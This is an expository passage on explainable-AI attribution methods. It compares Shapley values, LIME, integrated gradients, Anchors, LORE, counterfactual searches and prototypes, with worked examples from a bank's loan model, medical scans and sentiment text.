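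Methods in the same family also fail in the same way. In the comment with two insults, either insult is enough for the firm's model to flag it. Occlusion removes one insult at a time, which doesn't change the model's decision, so both insults score zero. Covert and colleagues show that permutation tests, feature ablation and two other methods that remove features one at a time have the same weakness, and can give near-zero scores to a group of features that matter together. Shapley values would give each insult half the credit. A grid of data types would put these methods in different columns, so a firm that learned of the problem with occlusion on text would have no reason to suspect the permutation test its analysts run on tables.

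Gradient methods can give a score of zero to a feature that changes the output. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a one-feature network that computes *b*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*). The output rises from 0 at the baseline *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1, then stays flat. At the input *x* = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, and so is the feature's score. Two propagation methods, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, fail in the same way because they also ignore neurons that are switched off for the given input. Integrated gradients gives the feature a score of 1, the full change in output.

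DeepLIFT and LRP avoid the flat region by comparing the input with a reference, but they can give different explanations for two networks that produce identical outputs for every possible input and differ only in their internal weights. The requirement that such networks receive the same explanation is called implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and LRP violate it because the steps they use in place of gradients do not combine correctly across layers. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP and SmoothGrad among the methods that satisfy this requirement. With LRP, a vendor could retrain the hospital's network, get the same diagnosis for every scan, and still produce a different heat map.

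Some negative results apply to far more than one family of methods. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a local post-hoc explanation of a complex model reveals nothing tangible about how the model decides, unless one also assumes that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. Without such an assumption, the explanation scores for one applicant don't rule out that the model treats an almost identical applicant entirely differently. The paper proposes giving people more than a single explanation. For instance, a bank could report how stable the explanation scores are around each application, whichever method it uses.

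### Proofs that methods agree

When methods have a common mathematical form, one can sometimes prove that two of them are the same. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression returns exact Shapley values if one drops the penalty and uses the weight

$$\pi(z')=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)}$$

where |*z′*| is the number of features present. The weight is infinite when all or none are present, which forces the fitted model to match the output exactly in those two cases. KernelSHAP is this version of LIME. Covert and colleagues added further cases. With equal weights and no penalty, the regression returns the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value from the study of voting. With weight only on the full input and on copies that lack one feature, it returns the scores that occlusion would give.

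Sarpong and Commey collect more results of this kind, connecting propagation methods with gradient methods. For example, one version of LRP equals gradient times input on networks with a common type of neuron and no constant terms. A user who runs both methods on such a network learns nothing from their agreement, because the algebra guarantees it.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, brought eight methods under one formula. Each finds the simple model *g* that best matches the black box over some neighbourhood *Z* of random changes *ξ* to the input:

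$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Z}\;\ell(b,g,x,\xi)$$

The methods differ in the neighbourhood and the measure of error *ℓ*. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion switch features on and off and compare outputs. SmoothGrad adds a little random noise and compares gradients. Integrated gradients scales the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1, and as that factor approaches 1, the method becomes gradient times input.

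They also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the distance between the black box and the best simple model. So no method can be called best until someone specifies which changes to the input matter.

Han and colleagues' test on a linear model shows that methods sharing a label such as "feature importance" can return different quantities. Suppose a credit score adds 0.5 points for every year in a job, and an applicant has worked for ten years. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient return 0.5, the model's coefficient. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input return 5, the coefficient multiplied by the value, if zero is the baseline. They prefer the first result because it recovers the model, but an applicant who wants to know what made up their score would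 need the second.

The same split appears in tests of the methods. On a network that predicts life expectancy, methods that return products did best when the test set features to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when it added noise. Covert and colleagues found a similar bias on handwritten digits. They measured how much the model's error rose as they deleted the most important pixels, so a higher score was better. When the test replaced pixels with zeros, Shapley values computed with zeros scored 10.3, and Shapley values computed with a second network that could handle missing pixels scored 4.4. When the test used that second network instead, the scores were 0.5 and 3.2, respectively. Someone who reads a benchmark without knowing how the methods and the test remove features may pick a method only because it removes them in a similar way to the test.

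However, Han and colleagues base their closing advice on the data. They recommend methods that add noise for continuous inputs, and LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion for binary inputs. They consider none of the eight methods suitable for features with several separate values. These categories are still properties of the input, though they differ from the columns for tables, images and text. The bank's table probably contains all three kinds of input.

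Unifying frameworks also leave out many methods. Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation do not fit Han and colleagues' formula. The 26 methods that Covert and colleagues cover all return either scores or a subset of features, and Sarpong and Commey exclude rules, counterfactuals and examples. The theory is strongest for feature importance, so it would be of little help to a bank that wants a counterfactual.

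### Eleven surveys and their labels

Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, examined eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found four approaches to grouping explanation methods. One groups them by functioning, meaning how they extract information from the model, and his main example is Samek and Müller. Another groups them by result: feature importance, surrogate models or examples. A conceptual approach gives each method several separate labels, such as local or global and post-hoc or intrinsic. A mixed approach combines the other three in one tree.

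Speith thinks grouping by functioning suits people who want to develop methods, because it quickly shows them which principles exist. Speith thinks grouping by result is better for people choosing a method for an application, since they usually know what kind of explanation their users need. The removal framework supports the first claim, as the empty places in its grid led directly to 68 new methods. The second claim is plausible for the bank, but Speith did not test it with anyone who was choosing a method.

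Speith also found that papers often classify the same method differently. McDermid and colleagues call DeepLIFT perturbation-based and integrated gradients gradient-based. Samek and Müller place DeepLIFT among the methods that use the model's structure and integrated gradients among the local perturbations. Both classifications are defensible. Integrated gradients computes gradients at a series of altered inputs. DeepLIFT passes scores back through the layers, and those scores are differences from a reference input. A scheme that gives each method only one place has to ignore part of what these algorithms do. Speith treats gradients as a way of using a model's structure, whereas Samek and Müller count them as perturbations.

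Labels that describe a method's result are no more reliable. Belle and Papantonis classify counterfactuals as local explanations, while McDermid and colleagues classify them as example-based. LIME appears as a surrogate model, as "explanation by simplification" and as feature importance. The first two labels name the same category, but a newcomer would be unlikely to guess that. The third is also correct, because LIME fits a surrogate model whose coefficients are importance scores.

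Speith concludes that classifying methods by functioning alone or by result alone is not enough. Perturbing inputs can produce importance scores or a surrogate model, and a surrogate can come from perturbing inputs or from using the model's structure, so a reader can't infer one label from the other. He proposes a taxonomy that records both for every method, along with the input data and the output format, and allows more than one label under each. He also proposes a database and a decision tree for choosing methods.

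## What changes when one algorithm moves between tables, images and text

Speith's taxonomy would have to label LIME with tables, images and text, because LIME runs on all three. Such cases are the main objection to grouping methods by data type. If the same algorithm appears under every data type, the grouping may separate things that belong together, and a bank that already uses LIME on loan applications gains little from finding it again under images.

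### How much the columns overlap

Much of the evidence against grouping methods by data type comes from Bodria and colleagues' own survey, which groups them that way. A table in the 2021 version marks most feature-importance methods as suitable for any data, and the 2023 version covers at least seven methods in more than one of its sections on tables, images and text. LIME is in all three. SHAP, CEM (which returns counterfactuals) and MMD-CRITIC (which selects prototypes) are in the sections on tables and images. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and L2X (which selects a small set of informative features) are in the sections on images and text.

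The explanation types overlap too. Bodria and colleagues concede that "SMs [saliency maps] are the correspondent of FI [feature importance] for images". Most of the overlap is therefore in feature importance. This overlap matters little to a bank that wants a rule, since the rule methods accept only tables.

### The step that depends on the data

Running LIME on a scan instead of a table requires changing the part of the method called the interpretable representation. *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) studies this part. In LIME's formula it is *z′*, a list of ones and zeros that shows which parts of the input are present or absent.

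The black box can't run on a list of ones and zeros, so the program also needs a way back. Let *h* be the function that turns the list into an altered input. A list of all ones gives back the original, and the Shapley value's *v(S)* is the model's output when only the features in *S* have a 1:

$$h(1,\dots,1)=x,\qquad v(S)=b\big(h(z'_S)\big)$$

LIME and KernelSHAP fit their linear models the same way whether the input is a loan application or a scan. The function *h* depends on the type of data, and someone has to define it by choosing the features and what replaces a missing one. Sokol and Flach complain that researchers commonly reuse an existing representation without asking whether it suits the case.

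| Choice | Table | Image | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as one feature | A column, or a range of values in it | A superpixel | A word or phrase |
| What "absent" means | An average, or a value from another row | A grey, black or blurred patch | A deleted word or a mask token |
| What an unrealistic result looks like | A 20-year-old with 30 years in one job | A dog with black polygons over it | A sentence with no verb |

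### Choosing the features

Text is the easiest case because a program can split a comment at the spaces and treat each word as a feature. In *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, Sokol and Flach (2024) note that this ignores word order and the effect of words appearing together. They suggest adding groups of words, called n-grams, as features.

For images, single pixels mean little to a person, so LIME uses superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes them as larger than single pixels but smaller than whole objects. The program draws these patches without medical knowledge, so in a medical scan it may cut a tumour in half or join it to healthy tissue. Sokol and Flach say that letting the user draw the regions usually works better, but hospital staff can't do that for thousands of scans.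 Bodria and colleagues found that LIME's segmentation sometimes treated an entire low-resolution image as one superpixel, which leaves no other feature to compare it with.

Tables cause the most trouble, even though their columns already have names. LIME usually divides a numerical column into ranges, so the feature becomes "income is in the same range as this applicant's". Incomes below the range and incomes above it are both coded as 0, whereas for a word, 0 only means that the word is missing.

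Suppose the bank's model gives an approval probability of 0.2 for incomes below 25,000, 0.5 for incomes from 25,000 to 40,000, and 0.8 above that. For an applicant in the middle range, switching income off means replacing it with a value from one of the other two ranges. If the program draws from them equally often, the average output is still 0.5, so income scores zero. The applicant would conclude from this score that income made no difference, even though the model depends heavily on it.

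Converting a list of ones and zeros back into an input is also random for tables. To switch a feature off, the program picks one of the other ranges at random and then a value within it, so two runs on the same application can give different scores. For text and images, each list gives exactly one altered input once the user has chosen how to split the input and what colour to use for the patches.

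Sokol and Flach propose letting a decision tree choose the ranges, so that the cuts fall where the output changes. They compared this with the usual method of cutting each column into quarters, measuring how similar the outcomes were within each group of records. On a dataset of Boston house prices, a tree with 80 groups did better than quarters with 441. On a diabetes dataset, a tree with 224 groups did better than quarters with 428. They used recorded outcomes in place of a model's output, so the test measures how well the ranges follow the data. The gain for explaining a particular black box could be larger or smaller. The journal version recommends no more than three ranges per column.

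### Choosing what "absent" means

Most text classifiers accept inputs of any length, so a program can delete a word and run the model on the rest. An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so the program has to paint over a patch of pixels (a superpixel) instead. By default, LIME fills the patch with its average colour.

Filling superpixels with their average colour can hide very little. Sokol and Flach took a photograph that a network classified as "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83% and covered every superpixel but one. The probability fell only to 77% when they used average colours, because the coloured patches still showed the dog's outline, but it fell to 9% when they used black.

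Sokol and Flach repeated the test on 100 photographs with Inception v3, an image classifier. They divided each photograph into between 5 and 40 superpixels, covered random selections of them, and compared eight ways of colouring the covered patches. Using each patch's average colour changed the model's output least. Black, white, red, green, blue, pink and random colours all had similar effects to one another. The gap between these and average colours widened as the superpixels got smaller, since a small patch is nearly one colour already. They conclude that users should avoid average colours.

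That conclusion assumes that a bigger change in the output means the patch hid more information. But black polygons may also lower the probability because the training data contained no such pictures. The dog photograph shows that average colours hide too little, but it doesn't show that black hides the right amount.

A fixed colour used as a baseline also has to be neutral for the model. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero even if it strongly affects the network's output.

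For example, suppose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the average gradient is 1 for two pixels, one in a dark mole (brightness 0.02) and one in the surrounding skin (brightness 0.70). With a black baseline, the mole pixel scores 0.02 and the skin pixel 0.70, so the skin appears 35 times as important. With a white baseline, if the average gradients stay the same, the scores are −0.98 and −0.30, so the mole appears more important because its score is larger in magnitude.

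*Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black baseline for its skin-cancer dataset because dark colour is strongly associated with melanoma, so the method would give the lesion almost no importance. Yet Sundararajan and colleagues used a black baseline on photographs of the retina, and the highest scores fell on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions. The hospital can therefore learn from the images column that it has to choose a baseline, but the choice depends on what dark pixels mean in its own scans.

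*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that any constant baseline makes its own pixel value unimportant, so replacing black with another colour only moves the problem to that colour. The paper's alternative, expected gradients, averages the scores over many baselines drawn from a dataset. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, also lists blurred images, random pixels and the image farthest from the input as baselines, and finds drawbacks in each. Random pixels avoid making black unimportant, but *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) argues that comparing a photograph with a noise image or an all-black one may not be meaningful, because the network was trained on neither.

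For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a different kind of baseline. A network represents each word as a vector, called an embedding, and they set all these vectors to zero, which no actual text would produce. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero stands for a word with no importance at all. The bank couldn't use this argument, because an applicant with an income of zero is far from neutral.

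Some methods compare the input with a baseline that the user never sees. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that gradient times input and LRP both implicitly use zero as this baseline. In an image, zero is usually black. In a table's income column, it may mean no income, or the average income if someone has rescaled the column to have an average of zero. Moving one of these methods from images to tables therefore changes what its scores mean, even if the developer changes no settings.

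### The same calculation on a loan and on a phrase

Even when the features and their replacements seem reasonable, the same formula can describe one model well and another badly. Take a loan model that looks at income and debt, and a sentiment model that reads the phrase "not bad", with 1 as the most positive rating. Suppose they give these outputs:

| Features known | Loan model | Sentiment model |
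|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Only income / only "not" | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Only debt / only "bad" | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.46 | 0.70 |

Averaging over the two possible orders gives these Shapley values for the loan:

$$\begin{aligned}
\phi_{\text{income}}&=\tfrac12\big[(0.60-0.40)+(0.46-0.30)\big]=+0.18\\
\phi_{\text{debt}}&=\tfrac12\big[(0.30-0.40)+(0.46-0.60)\big]=-0.12
\end{aligned}$$

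The scores add up to 0.06, the difference between 0.46 and 0.40. They also make sense. Income raises the output by 0.20 if it comes first and by 0.16 if it comes second, and +0.18 is a fair summary of both. For the phrase:

$$\begin{aligned}
\phi_{\text{not}}&=\tfrac12\big[(0.40-0.50)+(0.70-0.10)\big]=+0.25\\
\phi_{\text{bad}}&=\tfrac12\big[(0.10-0.50)+(0.70-0.40)\big]=-0.05
\end{aligned}$$

These add up to 0.20, the difference between 0.70 and 0.50, so the arithmetic is equally correct. But someone who sees "not" in strong green and "bad" in very pale red would think that "not" raises the rating a lot and "bad" hardly changes it. Yet "not" alone lowers the rating, and "bad" alone cuts it from 0.50 to 0.10. The score of −0.05 for "bad" doesn't describe either of its effects, because it is the average of a fall of 0.40 and a rise of 0.30.

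The difference between the two cases comes from the interaction, which is the part of the output that neither feature produces alone:

$$I=v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing)$$

*I* is −0.04 for the loan and +0.70 for the phrase, where it is larger than the effect of either word. With two features, each one's Shapley value is its effect alone plus half of *I*. The score for "bad" is therefore −0.40 + 0.35 = −0.05, and the list of scores doesn't show that two large numbers nearly cancelled.

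One remedy is to treat "not bad" as a single feature, which then scores +0.20. N-grams do this, but someone has to decide which words to join, and the explanation no longer shows how the words within the phrase interact. Tables can contain interactions this strong too, as when a loan model judges debt only in relation to income. In text they are hard to avoid, because negation works this way in ordinary sentences.

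The scores also depend on how the program removes a word. Instead of deleting "not", it could replace it with a mask token, which some language models are trained to treat as a hidden word. The hidden word before "bad" could be a negation, so the model might return 0.30 instead of 0.10. If the other three outputs stay the same, "not" now scores +0.15 and "bad" scores +0.05. The score for "bad" has changed from slightly negative to slightly positive, even though the model, the phrase and the formula are the same.

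### Unrealistic inputs in every column

All these methods run the model on inputs that nobody would submit. Shapley values mix the features of the real input with replacement values, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that some of the mixtures may be very unlike anything in the training data. They suspect, but haven't tested, that this distorts the scores. Their own method has the same problem, because it runs the model on dimmed copies of a photograph or, for text, on vectors that don't correspond to any word.

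A model learns little in training about combinations of features that don't occur in real data. Two loan models could give the same output for every real applicant but different outputs for a 20-year-old with 30 years in one job. An explanation method that tests that combination can give the two models different scores for the same applicant, even though their outputs match for every real applicant.

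The problem is also hard to detect, because an altered image may get a low score either from the missing evidence or from the strangeness of the picture. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an empirical test that separated faults of the altered data from faults of the model or the explanation method, so they turned to axioms. They consider the problem less serious for linear and logistic models, where removing a feature can't cause strange interactions.

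Counterfactual methods face the same difficulty, and researchers have addressed it in similar ways for tables, images and text. They add a model that has learned what real inputs look like and use it to limit how the method alters an input. Among the methods that Bodria and colleagues describe, C-CHVAE uses a network trained on the data to keep altered table rows from becoming outliers. CEM uses a network trained to reconstruct images to keep the altered image close to real ones, and CAT uses a language model to keep altered sentences meaningful.

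The same idea can supply a baseline for integrated gradients. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes MedXGAN, which uses a generative model to edit a medical image until the classifier's output is close to zero. The hospital could then compare a scan with a plausible version in which the classifier no longer detects the disease, rather than with a black square. But MedXGAN needs access to the classifier's internals, which the hospital may not have. The explanation also depends on the generative model, so if that model draws healthy tissue badly, the heat map may show its mistakes.

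The objection to grouping by data type therefore holds for unrealistic inputs but not for settings. Unrealistic inputs result from how these algorithms work, so a guide that mentions them only under images would leave the bank unprepared for them. The settings that decide whether the scores make sense (ranges or superpixels, a black patch or a deleted word) differ by data type. A guide organised only by algorithm would have to repeat all three sets of settings under both LIME and SHAP, and parts of them under integrated gradients.

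## Choosing an explanation for a model of tabular data

Before the bank chooses ranges and replacement values for its table, it has to decide which kind of explanation to send: feature importance, a rule, a counterfactual or a prototype. A model small enough to work through by hand shows how much these differ.

### One refusal explained four ways

Suppose the bank's model computes

$$\text{score}=0.4\times\text{income}-0.6\times\text{missed payments}$$

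with income in units of 10,000, and the bank approves anyone who scores 1.0 or more. Ten people apply:

| Applicant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Approved | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

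Applicant 4 earns 30,000, has missed one payment, and wants to know why the bank said no.

For feature importance, the bank can compare applicant 4 with the average applicant, who has an income of 4, 0.5 missed payments and a score of 1.3. Because this model only adds things up, each feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference from the average:

$$\phi_{\text{income}}=0.4\,(3-4)=-0.4,\qquad \phi_{\text{missed}}=-0.6\,(1-0.5)=-0.3$$

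The two values account for the whole gap of 0.7 between 1.3 and 0.6. But the average applicant is well above the threshold, and applicant 4 needed only 0.4 more points to pass. Suppose the bank compares applicant 4 with someone who only just passes, with an income of 2.5 and no missed payments. Income then gets a value of +0.2 and missed payments −0.6, so the missed payment replaces income as the main reason for the refusal. A bank that must give applicants the "principal reasons" for a refusal therefore has to be able to justify its choice of baseline.

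The rule that an applicant with an income below 4 and at least one missed payment is refused always holds. Such an income contributes less than 1.6 points and the missed payment subtracts at least 0.6, so the score stays below 1.0. Neither condition is enough alone. Applicant 3 passes with the same income as applicant 4, and applicant 6 passes with one missed payment, the same number as applicant 4.

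There are two simple counterfactuals. With an income of 4, applicant 4 would have scored exactly 1.0, and with no missed payment, 1.2.

As a prototype, the bank could describe applicant 7, a typical approved customer with an income of 5 and no missed payments. Applicant 4 differs from applicant 7 in both income and missed payments, so applicant 4 can't tell from the comparison that changing just one of them could have been enough for approval.

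| Explanation type | What applicant 4 receives | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Income −0.4, missed payments −0.3 | What put me below the average applicant, and by how much? |
| Rule | Income below 4 and at least one missed payment mean refusal | Which facts about me were enough for a refusal? |
| Counterfactual | Approval with an income of 4, or with no missed payment | What would have had to be different? |
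| Prototype | Income 5, no missed payments, approved | What does an approved applicant look like? |

All four explanations are accurate, but a reader can easily use the wrong one for their question. For example, income has the highest importance score, but earning 10,000 more would add 0.4 points, while a clean payment record would add 0.6.

Applicant 4 also can't undo a payment missed last year, so one of the two counterfactuals is useless as advice. It is still worth sending, because if the bank's record of that payment is wrong, applicant 4 will know that the error changed the decision.

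### How Anchors finds a rule

With two features and a formula, anyone can find the rule by algebra. For boosted trees with twenty columns, a program has to search for it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, describe a method that looks for a condition sufficient to fix the model's output. For a rule *R* that the input *x* satisfies, they define two quantities over altered inputs *z*:

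$$\text{precision}(R)=P\big(b(z)=b(x)\mid z\text{ satisfies }R\big),\qquad \text{coverage}(R)=P\big(z\text{ satisfies }R\big)$$

The program looks for the rule with the widest coverage whose precision reaches a threshold, which they set at 0.95. It can only estimate precision from samples, so it requires 95% confidence that the rule reaches the threshold. The search works as follows:

1. Start with an empty rule, which covers every applicant.
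2. Make a set of candidates by adding one condition that the applicant meets.
3. For each candidate, draw altered applications that satisfy it, taking the rest of each row from real data, and run the model on them.
4. Keep the ten candidates with the highest precision and go back to step 2.
5. Among the rules that reach the threshold, return the one with the widest coverage.

Step 3 takes most of the time. To save calls to the model, the program keeps sampling from the candidate that looks best and from its closest rival until it can tell which is better.

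Using the ten applicants above in place of altered applications, the search for applicant 4 gives these figures:

| Rule | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Income below 4 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 4 |
| At least one missed payment | 4 of 10 | 3 of 4 |
| Both conditions | 2 of 10 | 2 of 2 |

Each added condition raises precision here and reduces the number of people the rule covers.

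Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on a model of 400 boosted trees that predicted whether loans on the Lending Club website would go bad. One rule predicted a bad loan for any FICO credit score of 649 or less. For scores between 649 and 699, a rule predicting a good loan also required a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000. When applied to all the new loans they covered, the rules predicted the model's output correctly 99.3% of the time, and the average rule covered 28.4% of loans. On data about released prisoners, coverage fell to 4.8%, so a rule that explains one person's result may apply to hardly anyone else.

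The Anchors paper also applied LIME's linear explanations to all new cases, however far they were from the input being explained, and these explanations correctly predicted the boosted trees' output only 72% to 81% of the time. This is a little unfair to LIME, which describes the model only near one input. When the paper used LIME only where its prediction was confident enough to match the precision of Anchors, neither method had clearly better coverage.

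Anchors works worst for inputs close to the decision boundary, where almost any change reverses the output. For one person in the census data, whose probability of earning more than $50,000 was 0.57, the rule had nine conditions, including country, race, sex and occupation. Ribeiro and colleagues say a linear explanation may be better in such cases. For the bank, these would be the applicants who were narrowly rejected and have good reason to ask for an explanation.

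Speed can also be a problem, as some of these explanations took minutes. *MAnchors* (2025) changes the search to reuse and adapt rules already found, which should suit a bank that explains many similar refusals.

Ribeiro and colleagues used Anchors on text and images as well as tabular data, but Bodria and colleagues' 2021 table lists it as a method for tabular data only. A hospital that relied on that table would wrongly rule out Anchors for text or images.

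### How LORE finds a rule and its opposite

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, designed LORE specifically for tables. It returns a rule for the decision together with rules for the opposite decision:

1. Generate artificial applicants similar to the real one, half of whom the model refuses and half of whom it approves.
2. Fit a small decision tree to the model's decisions on them.
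3. Follow the real applicant down the tree. The conditions along the path form the rule.
4. Find the paths to the opposite decision that break the fewest conditions for this applicant. These are the counterfactual rules.

Step 1 uses a genetic algorithm, which mixes and mutates applicants over ten generations and keeps those that get the required decision while staying close to the original. "Close" has to make sense for numbers and categories together. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a review, describes the distance as a weighted sum. With *m* columns, *h* of them categorical, it is

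$$d(x,z)=\frac{h}{m}\,d_{\text{cat}}(x,z)+\frac{m-h}{m}\,d_{\text{num}}(x,z)$$

where *d*<sub>cat</sub> is the share of categories that differ and *d*<sub>num</sub> is a normalised distance between the numbers.

The LORE paper gives the example of a 22-year-old with no job and no car who is refused a loan of 10,000. The rule behind the refusal is that the applicant is 25 or younger, has no job and asked for more than 5,000. For the loan to be granted, one counterfactual rule requires an applicant over 25 and a smaller loan, and another requires a job as a clerk and a car.

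The number of broken conditions doesn't reflect how hard each one is to change. Raising one's income from 3 to 4 breaks one condition, but raising it from 3 to 40 would also break one if the tree had split there.

The counterfactual rules also come from the tree, not from the bank's model. If the tree split income at 3.8 instead of 4, Applicant 4 would read that an income of 38,000 is enough, but the model would score that application 0.92 and the bank would refuse it. The bank should run every counterfactual through its real model before posting the letter.

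### Searching for a counterfactual directly

Other methods skip the tree and search for the altered application itself. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who introduced counterfactuals to this field, look for the *x′* that minimises

$$\lambda\,\big(b(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x'),\qquad d(x,x')=\sum_i\frac{|x_i-x'_i|}{\text{MAD}_i}$$

where *y′* is the desired output and *λ* sets how much reaching it matters compared with staying close to *x*. MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much a feature usually varies. Dividing by it lets one add a change in income to a change in missed payments.

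This formula fails on the ten applicants. Six of them have no missed payments, so the median and the median deviation from it are both zero, and the program would divide by zero. Dividing by the standard deviations instead, which are 1.41 for income and 0.67 for missed payments, gives a distance of 0.71 for the change in income and 1.49 for the change in missed payments, so the search selects the change in income. With no scaling, both changes have a distance of 1. If the bank then counted income in thousands, the distance for the change in income would be 10, and the search would select the change in missed payments.

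The setting of *λ* matters too. With a target of 1.0 and *λ* = 10, the search stops at an income of about 3.78, because a further increase would add more to the distance penalty than it would remove from the error penalty. The score at that income is 0.91, which is still a refusal, so the bank has to raise *λ*, set the target a little above the threshold, or both.

If income had to stay fixed, the same search would move towards a third of a missed payment, the largest value that passes but one no applicant can have. Researchers therefore also want a counterfactual to be plausible, meaning it resembles real applications, and actionable, meaning the person could carry it out. If someone receives several counterfactuals, they should also be diverse, so that the person has a real choice.

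Bodria and colleagues describe two methods built around these demands. DiCE looks for several counterfactuals at once, and users can add constraints, for example to rule out doubling a salary. FACE links similar records in a dataset into a network and looks for a short path from the applicant to someone the model approves, passing only through regions with many real people. Both methods are model-agnostic, which matters for the bank because a search that follows gradients doesn't work on boosted trees.

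An actionability constraint can hide evidence of discrimination. In the LORE paper, one explanation of a criminal risk score includes a counterfactual rule that changes only the defendant's race, from African-American to Native American. The rule suggests that the model treats people differently by race, which a defendant's lawyer would want to know. But defendants can't change their race, so a program with an actionability constraint would hold it fixed and never return this rule. A bank could hold columns like race fixed when it writes advice to applicants and let them vary when it audits the model.

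For such an audit, the bank's risk officer may want counterfactuals that cover more than one case. *Region-Aware Minimal Counterfactual Rules for Model-Agnostic Explainable Classification* proposes collecting counterfactuals from different regions of the data, each changing a single feature, and turning them into rules for the whole model. The officer can then narrow these rules down to an individual.

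### Picking a prototype

MMD-critic chooses examples to represent a set of records. It compares the *n* records *x* with *m* prototypes *z* by their maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,z_j)+\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(z_i,z_j)$$

Here *k* measures the similarity of two records, from 1 for identical records down towards 0. The middle term rewards prototypes that resemble many records, and the last term penalises prototypes that resemble each other. With one prototype, the program picks the record with the highest average similarity to the set.

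If similarity among the six approved applicants falls with distance as *k* = exp(−distance²/2), applicant 7 has the highest average similarity, 0.55, just ahead of applicant 5 with 0.52. That makes applicant 7 the typical approved customer.

The method also returns criticisms, which are records that the prototypes represent badly. In this example the criticism is applicant 3, who has an income of 3 and no missed payments. Applicant 3 is the more useful comparison for applicant 4. They have the same income, but applicant 3 got the loan, so the payment record must have made the difference.

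Bodria and colleagues point out that MMD-critic analyses only the data. The example above reflects the model's behaviour only because the bank ran the method on the people its model had approved. TSP, the prototype method for tree ensembles, uses the trees to measure how similar records are.

Prototypes raise a privacy problem that scores and rules mostly avoid, because applicant 7 is a real customer and the bank can't put that customer's finances in someone else's letter. Bodria and colleagues describe a method that groups similar records and shows a representative of the group instead.

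### What the 2021 benchmark measured

Bodria and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP, Anchors and LORE on two public datasets, Adult (the census data) and German credit. They trained logistic regression, XGBoost and CatBoost models on each. The table gives their averages for XGBoost, with the result for Adult before the slash and German credit after it.

| Method | Fidelity | Faithfulness | Instability | Seconds, roughly |
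|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.977 / 0.999 | 0.03 / 0.16 | 10 / 26 | 0.1 / 0.03 |
| SHAP | 0.877 / 0.821 | 0.36 / 0.44 | 2 / 38 | 0.2 / 0.002 |
| Anchors | 0.978 / 0.802 | – | 27 / 121 | 5 / 2 |
| LORE | 0.982 / 0.982 | – | 30 / 726 | 50 / 4 |

LORE matches the model best overall, but it is slow, and its explanations change the most between similar people. The instability figures are averages of the Lipschitz ratio over 30 records. Bodria and colleagues conclude that none of the four methods is remarkably stable.

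Several of these numbers are hard to interpret. SHAP does not build a small model that can make predictions, so they measured its fidelity by training a separate classifier on the sum of its scores. They suggest that SHAP's low fidelity on CatBoost, 0.777 and 0.670, may mean it explains such models badly. But Shapley values add up to the model's output by construction, so the low figures may owe more to the extra classifier. For Anchors, they report a minimum precision of 0.40, far below the 0.95 its inventors used, which could partly explain its poor fidelity on German credit.

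SHAP scored higher than LIME on both datasets for faithfulness, the correlation between a feature's score and the effect of removing it. But its average on Adult was only 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.49 across 50 people, so for some of them the scores had no useful relation to what the model did.

The benchmark can't show whether a rule is better than a list of scores, as its makers acknowledged in 2023. Even the instability of LORE and SHAP can't be compared directly, because changes in rules and changes in scores are different kinds of quantity. The bank can use the table only to choose between LIME and SHAP, or between Anchors and LORE.

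Newer models for tables include tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which are neural networks pre-trained on a very large number of tables. Such a model takes a set of labelled records together with the new application and makes its prediction without further training. If the bank switched to one, its data type and choice of explanation types would stay the same, but it could no longer use TreeSHAP, which only works on tree-based models. Model-agnostic methods would still work, although each altered application would need another pass through a large network. The labelled records would also become part of the input, so the bank could remove some of them and see whether the decision changed.

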